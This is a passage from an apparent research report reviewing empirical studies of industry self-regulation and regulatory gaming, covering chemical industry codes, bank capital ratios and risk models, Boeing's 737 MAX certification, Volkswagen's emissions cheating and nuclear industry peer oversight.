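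The code might still have worked, because executives could embarrass companies that fell behind at meetings, and companies could learn from each other how to reduce waste cheaply. But King and Lenox also warned that the code could act as a smoke screen. If every member can advertise the same membership, outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, and a careless firm can cite its membership to defend itself after an accident.

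King and Lenox compared members' plants with those of other US chemical companies and found that members reduced pollution more slowly. But when they allowed for fixed differences between plants, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that neither result is strong evidence. Firms that found it hard to cut pollution may have been keener to join, which would explain the slower progress. The more careful comparison had to rely on the few plants that joined or left, and on poor data about how much each plant produced. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio to the previous year's output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

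To deal with selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed an instrument, a variable that affects whether a firm joins but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole while each of its plants pollutes separately. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the scheme without giving that plant any other reason to change. They also used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

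An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction for selection, pollution per employee was about 20% higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the scheme. After the correction, the gap was 3% to 5% and not statistically significant, so most of the original gap came from the kind of firm that joined. In some versions of the analysis, membership still raised pollution per employee by 7% to 9%.

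Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and published a less ambiguous result in 2013. Membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were reducing pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions. Membership also raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1%, so growth can't explain much of the increase.

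The instruments could still be invalid. They are valid only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much easier to clean up another plant with the same owner, which seems doubtful for a company with a central engineering department. A firm that joined a trade association decades ago may also differ from newer firms in ways that affect pollution today. And the plants report their own figures, so if the code led members to measure their releases more carefully, they would appear to pollute more even if they didn't.

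The choice of average matters too. In the early version, members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, and non-members' by only 2.6%. A few very dirty plants can dominate an average like that, whereas the main estimates describe the effect on a typical plant. The paper also found that the code worked better at dirtier plants and that cleaner ones were more likely to slack. Responsible Care could therefore have raised pollution at the typical plant while raising total pollution by less, or even reducing it.

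All these results concern pollution from routine operations. A plant can leak less solvent every year and still be at risk of an explosion, so they don't show whether the code reduced the danger that prompted the industry to write it.

### What changed when auditors arrived

The association eventually agreed that its members needed outside checks. From 2005, independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and facilities. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years.

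Vidovic and her co-authors used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other US chemical plants before and after certification began in 2005. Emissions fell in both groups. They fell slightly faster at members' plants after 2005, but the difference was not statistically significant, and members' emissions stayed higher throughout.

This was a preliminary draft, and an insignificant result doesn't prove that audits did nothing. The association announced the change in 2002, so some members may have improved before 2005, which would make the audits look less effective. Membership was also voluntary, so a company that disliked audits could leave. To limit this problem, the paper takes care over plants that entered or left just before or after the change.

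The most likely explanation is that companies could pass the audits without reaching any particular level of emissions. They only needed a management system that set environmental goals and tracked progress towards them. In the terms used for Burnat and Davidson's vendor, the audits ensured a better *v* but added little to the penalty for a low *e*.

The American Chemistry Council still publishes figures to show that its members are improving. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) put members' hazardous air pollutants 2% above their 2017 level, but 14% more facilities reported them, so the amount per reporting facility fell by about 11%. The 2025 edition showed a 6% reduction since 2017. Neither edition compares members with other firms.

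The evidence for audits looks better with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a facility has to hire an outside auditor, as Nemati, Zheng and Hu explain in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. The number of certified facilities in the United States grew from 639 in 1999 to 6,071 in 2013.

In a 2005 study, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. A 2006 study by Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion with a different method. Vidovic and colleagues consider these the two most systematic comparisons. Potoski and Prakash thought that outside audits might keep firms to their commitments even when nobody publishes the results.

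Other work on the standard is less encouraging. A 2005 study by King and others, also described by Vidovic and her co-authors, found that certification signalled to outsiders that a firm was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Some early favourable studies relied on questionnaires filled in by managers at certified firms, who had often made the decision to seek certification.

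Selection is again the main difficulty, because a facility that has just bought cleaner equipment may find it easier to pass an audit. Responsible Care's audits are a better test because every member had to accept them at about the same time. The association modelled those audits on ISO 14001, and members could get both certificates through a single audit. If audits of management systems reliably cut pollution, members' emissions should have fallen faster after 2005.

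### Targets, audits and threats

The schemes differed in what they asked for as well as in who checked:

| Scheme | What firms had to aim for | Who checked | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A percentage cut in named chemicals | Nobody, but plants reported their releases | Disputed, from none to a large cut |
| Responsible Care before outside audits | Goals each firm set for itself | The firm | None, or an increase |
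| Responsible Care from 2005 | Goals each firm set for itself | Outside auditors | No clear change |
| ISO 14001 | Goals each facility set for itself | Outside auditors | Probably a cut at certified facilities, but possibly because of which ones applied |

An outside auditor doesn't seem to be enough to make a voluntary programme work. 33/50 had the least formal checking, yet the evidence that it worked is at least as strong as the evidence for the audited schemes. It was also the only scheme to give firms a numerical target, which anyone with the inventory could compare with what a firm reported. Nicole Darnall, whose review pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes, also blamed weak goals for the disappointing results. She told EPOnline that specific and challenging goals led to better performance, and that some companies took credit for joining without really trying to meet the goals.

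None of these schemes had both a numerical target and an audit of actual emissions, though that would be the obvious combination to try next. So if 33/50 made a difference, we can't tell whether that was because of the target, the public data or something else about the scheme.

Ranking the schemes by the threat behind them is harder still. The best evidence comes from differences between firms in 33/50. Innes and Sam found that firms in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join and released less pollution. At the average level of membership, a 10% increase in members was associated with releases about 3% lower. This agrees with the state-level test by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett but has the same weakness, because states with many environmentalists differ in other ways. The result was also only marginally significant.

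Responsible Care began when firms seemed to face a serious threat of regulation, yet its members cut pollution no more than other firms did. Members may have been free-riding, since each could benefit from the programme's reputation without cutting its own pollution. Non-members may also have cut pollution because they feared regulation after Bhopal.

The code didn't prevent new regulation for long. According to Vidovic and her co-authors, laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. None of these studies can show whether the code delayed those rules, because a delay would have helped both members and non-members.

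## What did banks do when supervisors judged them by reported ratios?

Bank supervisors have far more power than the EPA had in its 33/50 programme, since they can send in examiners, restrict a bank's lending or order it to stop an unsafe practice. But they rely heavily on figures that banks calculate themselves, and of these they watch the capital ratio most closely.

### Two loans with the same weight

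A bank's capital is the money that its shareholders have put in or left in the business. Losses use up this money before they reach depositors. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure and have a reason to put in too little. Regulators therefore set a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk, then adding up the results. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, sorted assets into a few broad groups with weights from 0% to 100%. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), critics soon objected that a bank could choose the riskier assets within a group and earn more without needing more capital.

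Suppose that all mortgages have a weight of 50% and that the minimum ratio is 8%. A bank can make either of these loans:

| | Borrower with a secure income | Borrower with an insecure income |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Risk weight | 50% | 50% |
| Capital required | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of default in a year | 1% | 4% |
| Expected loss, if a default costs 40% of the loan | $800 | $3,200 |
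| Interest | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Interest minus expected loss | $9,200 | $10,800 |

A bank that replaced all its loans of the first kind with loans of the second would have four times the expected losses but the same capital ratio. It would also make more money in a normal year. If a recession tripled the default rates, the average loss on the second loan would be $9,600, more than the capital behind it.

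A bank could make riskier loans and still improve its ratio by raising some new capital. That capital would absorb some losses, but it might not be enough to make up for the added risk.

### Banks that applied for government aid

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US government announced that it would invest in banks through the Capital Purchase Program. Banks applied voluntarily, and the government turned some down. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared the banks that won approval with those that didn't.

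The 2012 version of their paper covers 416 publicly traded applicants, 329 of which won approval. A bank's loans could become riskier simply because riskier people applied, so the researchers looked at the mortgage applications that banks rejected as well as those they granted. They compared decisions within the same small neighbourhoods before and after the programme.

Banks approved for government aid became more willing to lend to people who wanted to borrow a lot relative to their income. Their approval rate for these applications rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to banks the government had turned down. Total lending didn't change significantly, so the aid seems to have changed who got loans more than how much banks lent. Approved banks also shifted towards riskier corporate borrowers and riskier securities.

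Regulators gave every mortgage a weight of 50%, so the shift towards riskier mortgages had no effect on the capital ratio. The ratio improved because of the new capital, while other measures got worse:

| Measure | Change at approved banks relative to denied banks |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital ratio, which counts only the most reliable capital | +13.6% |
| Holdings of riskier securities | +6.8% |
| Holdings of safer securities | −11.2% |
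| Loans written off | +6.2% |
| Volatility of earnings | +33.4% |
| Beta, or how strongly the share price moves with the market | +11.9% |
| Risk of default | +21.4% |

Duchin and Sosyura estimated the risk of default from a figure called the z-score:

*z* = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ volatility of the return on assets

A higher score means that a bank would need a more unusual loss to become insolvent. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 10% and volatility of 1% has a score of 11. If its capital rises to 11% but its volatility rises by a third, its score falls to about 9, so it is closer to failure despite having more capital.

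The government chose which banks to approve, and it may have picked banks that were about to become riskier anyway. The researchers therefore matched each denied bank with a similar approved one. They also used the fact that a bank was more likely to win approval if its headquarters were in the district of a member of Congress who sat on certain finance subcommittees. The results were similar. The second method is open to question because a bank with such a connection might also expect more help in future, which could encourage it to take risks whether or not it won approval.

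The expectation of help is a more general problem with using this study as evidence about engagement. A bailout gives a bank reason to think the government may rescue it again, which creates the ordinary moral hazard of insurance. Duchin and Sosyura's evidence suggests that this mattered. Fifty-one banks were approved for the money but declined it, and their lending became riskier by about as much as lending at the banks that took it. The study shows how risk can grow without affecting the measure that regulators watch, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dealing with a regulator.

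In the same data, banks that regulators had disciplined, for example by ordering them to stop an unsafe practice, approved fewer risky mortgages. Duchin and Sosyura also describe research on Germany, where a capital injection was compulsory, confidential and a sign that the bank was in trouble. Banks that received one generally took less risk afterwards. Government money may therefore encourage risk when it signals approval and discourage it when it brings closer scrutiny.

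### Banks that measured their own risk

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix the problem of broad groups. A bank could now apply to use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and it would have to hold more capital against loans to riskier borrowers. Supervisors approved the models but delegated the work of measuring risk to the banks.

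Behn and his co-authors studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, a bank estimated default risk for all its corporate loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the groups already moved to the new system.

The researchers could therefore compare estimates that saved the bank capital with estimates that didn't:

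| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–12 | Estimate affected the capital requirement | Estimate did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the new formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks estimated that the loans in the first column were safer, but more of them defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

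The two columns might contain different kinds of firm, so the study also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once. A firm's chance of defaulting within a year doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so both banks should have reached similar estimates. But for the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. For a typical unsecured loan of €100, this reduced the required capital from about €6 to €5.19.

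The bias was largest where it reduced required capital the most. Under the Basel II formula, a small change in the estimated probability of default changes required capital much more for a very safe borrower than for a risky one. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06%, and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firms. Among banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the bias disappeared.

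Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these unsecured loans, 76% more than the rules required. The banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. The rule was meant to lower risk per unit (*r*), but it let the largest banks increase scale (*k*) with less capital behind each loan.

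Banks' estimates were more biased for new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. There is little sign that banks lowered their old estimates after supervisors approved a model; the estimate for an existing loan didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new system.

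A likely explanation is that the models depended partly on judgement, for example about how well a firm was managed. Once a low risk estimate let the bank hold less capital, loan officers had less reason to record bad news, much as Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model would predict. This is also an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

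The authors don't accuse the banks of fraud, and other explanations are possible. Banks might have started with the groups of loans for which their models were too optimistic, although supervisors tried to prevent this by checking how well each model worked. The approved models ranked borrowers by risk of default well, and slightly better than the other models did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

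Higher interest may also have compensated the banks for the higher risk, but it would protect depositors only if the banks kept the money, and these banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during the period.

Basel III, the next version of the agreement, still lets banks use their own models but limits how far those models can reduce capital requirements. US agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a Columbia Law School blog.

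### Under-reported trading risk

Banks also report the risk of the shares, currencies and other assets that they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only on rare days. A day when it loses more than that is called an exception. As Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng explain in slides on their research, the capital requirement depends on both:

required capital = multiplier × reported value-at-risk

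The multiplier depends on the number of exceptions in the past year, so a bank that reports too little risk should eventually face a higher one, but the increase may be too small to deter underreporting. Suppose the multiplier is 3 for a bank with few exceptions and 4 for a bank with many. A bank with a true value-at-risk of $10 million needs $30 million of capital if it reports honestly. If it reports $7 million, it needs only $21 million. Even after exceptions raise its multiplier to 4, it needs $28 million, still $2 million less than if it had reported honestly.

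*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter. Exceptions are days when a bank's trading losses exceed its own reported risk estimate. This pattern was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. The reports were therefore least informative during systemic stress, when supervisors most needed them.

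Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because they reduce a bank's capital and also cause bigger losses than a model based on calmer years would predict. To rule this out, the study used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting suddenly changes. The results there supported the study's explanation that banks were trying to save capital.

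A bank can report less risk without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing how many years of past prices to use or how to simulate future ones. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand. They found that these choices systematically affected reported risk and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods.

### Bond losses that didn't count

More recent work has found similar behaviour with government-backed bonds, which have little risk of default. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, the market value of existing bonds fell. Many US banks could leave these losses out of their regulatory capital as long as they didn't sell the bonds.

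Suppose a bank paid $100 million for bonds that are now worth $85 million. If it sells them, it loses $15 million of regulatory capital. If it keeps them, its capital ratio stays the same, but it will lose more if rates rise again. It may also have to sell at a bad time if depositors withdraw their money.

In *Underwater*, Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026) found that exposed banks bought fewer new bonds but rarely sold the ones they had. Banks systematically avoided sales that would turn a paper loss into an actual one, especially if they could exclude paper losses from regulatory capital. According to slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2025), about half of this reluctance came from managing regulatory capital. Banks were also more reluctant to sell at a loss when their stock market value was below their book value, so they weren't concerned only with how supervisors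 saw them.

*Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) reports that banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities as rates rose, which reduced the effect of the rate rises on their reported capital. The banks most vulnerable to a run also cut back their existing protection against further rate rises.

Most of this was legal, and the researchers found it in regulatory filings and other data that supervisors also had. Supervisors could have added up the losses themselves, whereas those in Germany would have had to discover that the banks' estimates were too low. But the official ratio gave banks little reason to act on the losses.

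### Lobbying and leniency

A bank can also try to influence what supervisors do about the risks they find. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against US commercial and savings banks that lobbied than against similar banks that didn't.

Lobbying banks were also riskier and less profitable than other banks, possibly because banks in trouble have more reason to lobby. But we would expect regulators to take more action against troubled banks, which makes the leniency toward lobbying banks harder to explain.

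A well-run bank may lobby for an innocent reason, to show officials that it is sound so that they can spend their time on other banks. Lambert thinks this explanation fits his results poorly, because the banks that lobbied were not the sound ones. He considers the results more consistent with regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry instead of the public. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a more cautious brief on the same research, says that moral hazard probably contributed to the extra risk, but that an exchange of information is hard to rule out as one of the motives.

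Lambert's finding is similar to Innes and Sam's estimate for 33/50 participants, although the banks had promised nothing in return. It is probably the closest evidence from banking on the moral hazard of engagement, because it connects a firm's dealings with officials to both leniency and risk. But it doesn't show whether banks take more risk because they expect leniency or seek leniency because they have already taken the risk.

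### What happened when supervisors paid more attention

Two studies of how much attention supervisors gave banks suggest that closer supervision achieves a good deal. It would achieve little if banks could always move their risk to wherever supervisors weren't looking.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of how supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, spent their time. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each one. A bank might be the fourth largest in its district, while a bank of the same size is the twelfth largest in another. Banks in a district's top five received 15% to 50% more hours of supervision than similar banks outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New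 York.

The banks that got more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and more stable results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They were just as profitable as the others and grew at the same rate, so there is no sign that faster growth offset the lower risk.

A bank's rank in its district isn't quite random. The largest bank in a region may have better managers or a more careful board, and the researchers could control only for differences they could measure. A leading local bank may also have more influence over its supervisors, but that would tend to make the benefits of their attention look smaller.

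The other study looked at a sudden loss of supervision. In the early 1980s, the office that supervised savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, in several US states moved to another city. Of the 48 people in its supervision department, 37 chose not to move, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Most of the 11 who stayed with the office were junior administrators, and two field agents had to monitor almost 500 thrifts.

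Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that these thrifts made riskier loans and more of them, so their total risk rose. They also grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

The thrifts hadn't chosen to lose their examiners, which avoids the usual selection problem. They also faced the same regulations as thrifts in other districts, so the rules alone hadn't been limiting their risk-taking. In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 staff from other parts of the country to conduct intensive examinations for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a 2017 version of their paper that the additional risk-taking stopped after these examiners arrived.

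A regional slump is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though it might have caused some of the failures. Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor. The effect may still be unusually large, because many thrifts in the 1980s were in poor financial condition and had insured deposits, which gave them more reason to gamble than a healthy bank would have.

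Closer supervision could do harm if banks that have to admit their losses stop lending to sound businesses. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2022) tested this by studying banks that came under stricter supervisors when the US government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Those banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. This result is at least consistent with the researchers' suggestion that strict supervision might change how banks assess and manage their loans.

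### Which checks constrained risk

The evidence best supports supervision by examiners who spend time on individual banks and can order changes. The thrifts provide the clearest evidence, because the written rules stayed the same while the number of examiners fell and then rose. Duchin and Sosyura's results for disciplined banks are consistent with this, although regulators chose which banks to discipline.

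The ratios probably also limited risk to some extent. A bank with more capital can absorb more losses, and these studies give no evidence that banks would be safer without a minimum. But where a bank could choose riskier assets with the same risk weight, lower its own risk estimates or delay recognizing a loss, it took some risk that the ratio didn't measure. This was worst at banks with little capital, the ones the ratio was supposed to identify.

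Approving a bank's risk model doesn't seem to have been enough to make its estimates accurate. German supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it, and the rules required banks to check their models every year, yet the estimates were still too low five years after the reform. Similarly, the auditors who visited Responsible Care's members checked management systems and had little effect on emissions. Supervisors could have learned more by comparing each bank's estimates with how often its borrowers defaulted, other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, or the interest it charged.

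The studies of attention don't show which part of an examiner's work mattered most. Examiners may have found bad loans that the ratios missed, or banks may have been more careful because they expected a visit. If the banks' caution mattered most, leniency towards banks that lobby could undo much of the benefit, even if examiners still found every problem.

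## What happened when manufacturers and plant operators helped to police themselves?

Bank examiners rely on figures from the banks, but they work for the government. In some other industries, firms do some of the inspecting themselves. Boeing employees certify aircraft on behalf of the US government, carmakers run most of the emissions tests on their own cars, and the companies that operate American nuclear plants inspect each other.

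People study Boeing's 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars because the checking failed, and US nuclear power because it seems to have worked. These best-known cases were selected for their outcomes, so they can show how self-policing goes wrong or right, but not how often. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated certification work for decades before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. HSToday's report on a government review after the crashes notes that the agency has historically had an excellent safety record.

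### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* on the travel blog View from the Wing. The agency therefore authorises a unit of Boeing employees to do some of the work. They run tests, approve designs and sign certificates as legal representatives of the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Other Boeing engineers supply the data they use, and the FAA audits the unit.

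Boeing was in a hurry to develop the 737 MAX because its main rival, Airbus, had begun to offer a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. The MAX was an update of the 737, a design from the 1960s. Airlines would save money if pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without extra simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training.

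The new plane had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far, based on a single sensor's readings.

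The FAA knew about the first version of MCAS. But the officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know it had changed, and they agreed when Boeing asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots and nobody else, and a jury later acquitted him.

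In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX* (2020) recounts. In both cases a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing and the FAA followed the established process when certifying the 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. But the process dealt poorly with new technology in an old model, and the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, until after the first crash. The inspector general also reported concerns that employees in Boeing's certification unit faced undue pressure.

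Congressional investigators were harsher. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The factors they listed included production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that even after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions.

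Moral hazard explains part of this. Boeing gained from a quick approval, and the FAA could see only some of what the company knew. But the crashes and the grounding of the plane cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so its managers would have had a strong reason to fix MCAS if they had understood the danger. Some of the failure was probably ordinary error, such as the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds. An independent engineer might have caught that error even if everyone at Boeing had been honest.

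### How delegation changed after the crashes

The FAA left most of Boeing's delegated work in place, but it took back the final certificate for each new plane:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA staff begin to issue the final certificate for every new 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | They do the same for the 787, after production defects |
| August 2023 | FAA officials try to return the authority to Boeing |
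| January 2024 | A panel blows out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the attempt stalls |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA start to issue certificates in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Boeing issues all of them again |

This certificate confirms that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The danger of MCAS was in the approved design, so having FAA staff sign the certificate for every 737 MAX from the beginning would not have prevented the crashes. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 addresses the problem more directly by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and forbidding them to interfere with employees who act on the agency's behalf.

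The FAA's two attempts to return the authority to Boeing relied on very different evidence. In 2023, according to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that officials had no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the 787 decision was based on three inspections. For the second attempt, the FAA (2026) compared weeks when Boeing issued certificates with weeks when FAA staff did, and found comparable production quality over eight months.

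The alternating weeks largely avoid the selection problem, because the week determined who signed for each plane. But Boeing knew the results would determine whether it got its authority back, so it had an unusually strong reason to be careful. The FAA will keep inspecting and auditing the factories, but now that Boeing signs every week, the FAA can no longer make the same comparison to see whether standards slip.

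The 737 MAX crashes hurt Airbus far less than they hurt Boeing. US regulators grounded the plane for about 20 months, and in 2019 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing. An aircraft maker can expect to gain customers after a careless rival has an accident, so it has little reason to help that rival improve.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

US regulators let carmakers test their own models for emissions, and the regulators then retest some of them. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The conditions are the same for every model, so the results are easy to compare, but the test is also easy to recognise.

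Volkswagen wanted to sell Americans diesel cars that were clean, cheap and fuel-efficient. The United States had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Controlling them can use more fuel, wear out other parts of the exhaust system or require a tank of fluid the owner has to refill. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in a US court and admitted that its engineers had turned to software that cheated emissions tests when they couldn't design an engine that both met the limits and would sell.

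Volkswagen had installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the EPA said emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and paid West Virginia University to measure three of them. The researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens had passed in a California laboratory.

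The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car driven 12,000 miles in a year would emit 0.84 kg if it just met the limit, and between 13 and 29 kg at 15 to 35 times the limit.

The road tests cost less than $100,000. The university published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It recalled the cars for a software update that December, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

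This is an unusually clear case of proxy compliance, because a single piece of software separated visible safety (*v*) from substantive mitigation (*e*). It also supports He's simulation, in which a check on harmful outcomes did more good than a more precise rule. California already had skilled staff and good laboratories, but it learned about the cheating only when someone measured the cars' emissions in normal use.

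Tests in Europe found that diesels from many of Volkswagen's rivals also emitted several times the legal limit on the road. Some had software that turned down the emissions controls in cool weather, which the makers said protected the engine. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests for new models.

*Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors, found that the scandal also reduced other German brands' sales in the United States. That shared reputation should have given German carmakers a reason to watch each other, but Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for this in 2021. If none of the three did better than the legal minimum, regulators and customers had less evidence that anyone could.

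### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, other operators feared that the public would turn against all of them. The head of Detroit Edison told his counterparts that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", according to a book by Joseph Rees cited in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012). That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants and train its staff.

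Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that this shared danger made the operators restrain one another. Suppose there are 50 operators, and each would lose $4 billion if an accident closed the whole industry. For $10 million, any one of them could lower its chance of an accident by 0.05 percentage points. The improvement would save that operator only $2 million in expected losses, so it wouldn't spend the money. But the improvement would save the 50 operators a combined $100 million. If all 50 made it, each would pay $10 million and save $100 million.

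Each operator would still prefer to free-ride on the others, as in any industry that regulates itself. INPO limited this by including every nuclear utility and by making carelessness unpleasant for the people in charge. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, describes how it does so. James Ellis used to run INPO, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Taylor and Wolak give a similar account:

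- Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant. INPO had made more than 1,200 such visits by 2010, or over 16 per plant.
- INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the managers.
- Each plant gets a grade from 1 to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO shows all the chief executives how their companies rank. One of them called it "management by embarrassment".
- The grades affect insurance. Operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

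Operators also pay for one another's accidents. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed a plant's own liability insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute too, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would bear some of the cost of a very large accident.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, so the public can't use them to judge a plant. At first it sent them to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal, and inspectors softened their language. INPO then began to give each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis says discussions became more candid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, doesn't have to rely on what INPO tells it, because it stations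 its own inspectors at every plant.

Taylor and Wolak's main example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found poor management there, and serious problems again a year later. Its president then wrote to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but many problems remained. INPO then formed a panel of industry figures, whose harsh criticism led the owner's board to push out the company's top managers. Safety improved under their successors.

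INPO didn't do this alone. In March 1987 the NRC had ordered the plant shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The owner couldn't restart it without the NRC's permission and was losing money every day. INPO had spent years urging the company to change, but the managers left only after the NRC had closed the plant.

### Whether INPO made the plants safer

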